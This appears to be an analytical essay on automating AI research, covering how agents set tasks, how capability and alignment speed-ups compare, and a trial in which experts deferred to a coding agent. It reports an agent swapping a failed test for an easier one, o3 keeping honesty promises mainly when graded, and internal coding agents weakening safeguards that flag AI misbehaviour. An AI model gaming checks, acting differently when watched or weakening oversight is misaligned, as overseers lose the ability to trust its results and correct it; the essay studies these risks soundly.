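If agents could turn an open-ended goal into well-specified tasks, other agents could carry out those tasks and people would no longer be the bottleneck. The first agent would have to choose a question, pick a measure of success and decide what result is good enough. Agents can already do part of this. In *Into the Unknown*, a model wrote the first draft of the conditions that each research paper had to meet, but scientists had to edit it.

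Choosing the question is harder to delegate to agents because they can't reliably tell which ideas are good. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators, including the strongest models tested, agreed only weakly with the scientists. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that a supposed effect doesn't exist), which people do more freely. An agent that never proposes null hypotheses will rarely try to show that an accepted finding is wrong.

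The study also suggests that models can learn some of this judgment. Evans trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. It predicted their ratings up to 27% better than the leading models did and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. A developer could use such a model to reward agents for proposing good questions.

But agents trained on these ratings would also learn the scientists' biases. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. The agents might therefore propose safe variations on existing work, a weakness models already showed in Epoch's staff tasks.

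An agent that writes its own test can also make the test easier. The agent in the plasma study failed one comparison and replaced it with another, which it mostly passed. One remedy would be to have a separate agent write the specification and lock it before the work starts. The agent doing the work then couldn't change the test halfway, but two copies of the same model may overlook the same problem.

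Capability research has an advantage here because researchers can use later results to check whether a specification was good. Suppose an agent writes ten tests for small models, each meant to predict which training methods will help a large one. Once the company has trained the large model, it can see which tests predicted the result and reward the agent for those. Agents could gradually learn to write better tests this way. But each round of feedback would require an expensive training run, so they would learn slowly unless medium-sized models were informative enough to use instead.

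### Capability research and alignment research

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, and to detect when they don't. If capability research is easier to score, automation will speed it up more. Suppose agents can do 70% of a company's capability research and 40% of its alignment research, and do that work ten times faster than people. Capability research then goes 2.7 times faster overall, and alignment research only 1.6 times faster. To keep the two in balance, the company would have to increase its alignment staff by about 73%, assuming the new people were as productive as the old.

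OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher can also work on alignment. But it says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

The main difficulty with scoring alignment is that a model may behave well in a test because it knows what the test rewards. The late version of o3, for example, kept its promise to be honest far more often once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An automated alignment researcher assigned to reduce broken promises could greatly lower the rate just by telling the model what the grader wants, but the model might still break its promises whenever it thought nobody was grading. Pretraining loss is harder to game this way, because a model can't lower its loss on unseen code without predicting the code better.

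Some alignment tasks have a trustworthy score. For example, researchers can train models to have a hidden preference that the researchers know, as Højmark and colleagues did to test their own method, and ask an agent to develop a method that identifies it. The agent could then improve its method by optimizing the share of correct identifications.

The drawback is the same as with InsightBench's planted insights. An agent that does well can find the preferences that researchers thought to plant, but it may not notice misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. Success by automated alignment researchers on a task with a single score would therefore be weak evidence that they can handle the more open-ended parts of alignment, such as deciding which dangers to look for.

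Capability and alignment research are also less separate than the arithmetic implies. Safety teams need code, experiments and monitoring software as much as other teams do, and agents can help with all of these. A company can also shift people towards the slower work. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The count measures effort, so alignment research may not have made 77% more progress.

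Companies tend to move computing to wherever researchers can use it. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing was reallocated to other models. Although this computing moved between models rather than from safety to capabilities, companies will have a similar reason to use extra computing for capability research if agents can use it to improve scores more easily than to improve alignment.

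Agents can also weaken safety measures while doing ordinary work. EconoTimes mentions an October report in which OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had taken routine instructions as permission and weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The instructions evidently didn't specify how far the agents could go, and the agents misjudged it.

### How firmly people hold the judgment left to them

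The argument so far assumes that people make the decisions companies leave to them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption, with the agent writing the code and giving advice while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic tested this assumption in a randomized trial.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professionals in causal inference (estimating cause and effect from data) to analyse an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code and then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Others concerned the statistical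 method and which farms to include.

In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and the participants didn't know this. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had instructions to argue honestly for its option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

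The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched its randomly chosen option 50% of the time. If they followed the agent on some decisions and chose independently on the rest, matching it by chance on half of those, then the agent determined 72% of the decisions (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86).

When analysts already favoured one option, an agent that favoured the other raised their chance of switching by an estimated 53 percentage points.

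The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was less clear. A coin flip also decided which recommendation it would favour, and this shifted the analysts' choices by an estimated 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the options the agent had favoured during the analysis alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This result was exploratory and needs confirmation, but it is plausible because the choice of measure and method affects the estimate, which affects the recommendation. A company that asks people only to approve the final decision may be involving them after the agent has already influenced it.

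More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A manager who read these justifications would have had little reason to suspect the agent's influence.

Both options were defensible, so the trial doesn't show that the analysts made bad decisions. Following the agent was a reasonable way to save time, especially in a task of about an hour with nothing real at stake. Analysts might also follow a persuasive colleague, and they might resist an agent that argued for something clearly wrong. Cornelißen adds that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor flaw, since flexible analysis is unlikely to produce an effect as large as the one on the analytical decisions.

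Deference is a bigger problem when many people use the same agent. In the study of red cards in football, 29 teams of analysts reached different results from the same data, so readers could see that the answer depended on the method. If all 29 teams had used an agent with the same preferences, they might have made many of the same choices. Their agreement would have looked like strong evidence, even though it came from one model. Companies that rely on a single model for much of their alignment research face the same risk.

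Deference also changes the speed-up calculation, because the ceiling of 3.3 assumes that people spend 30 days on decisions that agents make badly. If people accept the agent's suggestions within minutes, the project takes little more than seven days and the ceiling no longer applies, but nobody supplies the judgment that the agents lack. A company could ask researchers to write down their choices and reasons before they see the agent's advice, so that it can measure how often the advice changes them. This would preserve more independent judgment but use up some of the time that the agents save.
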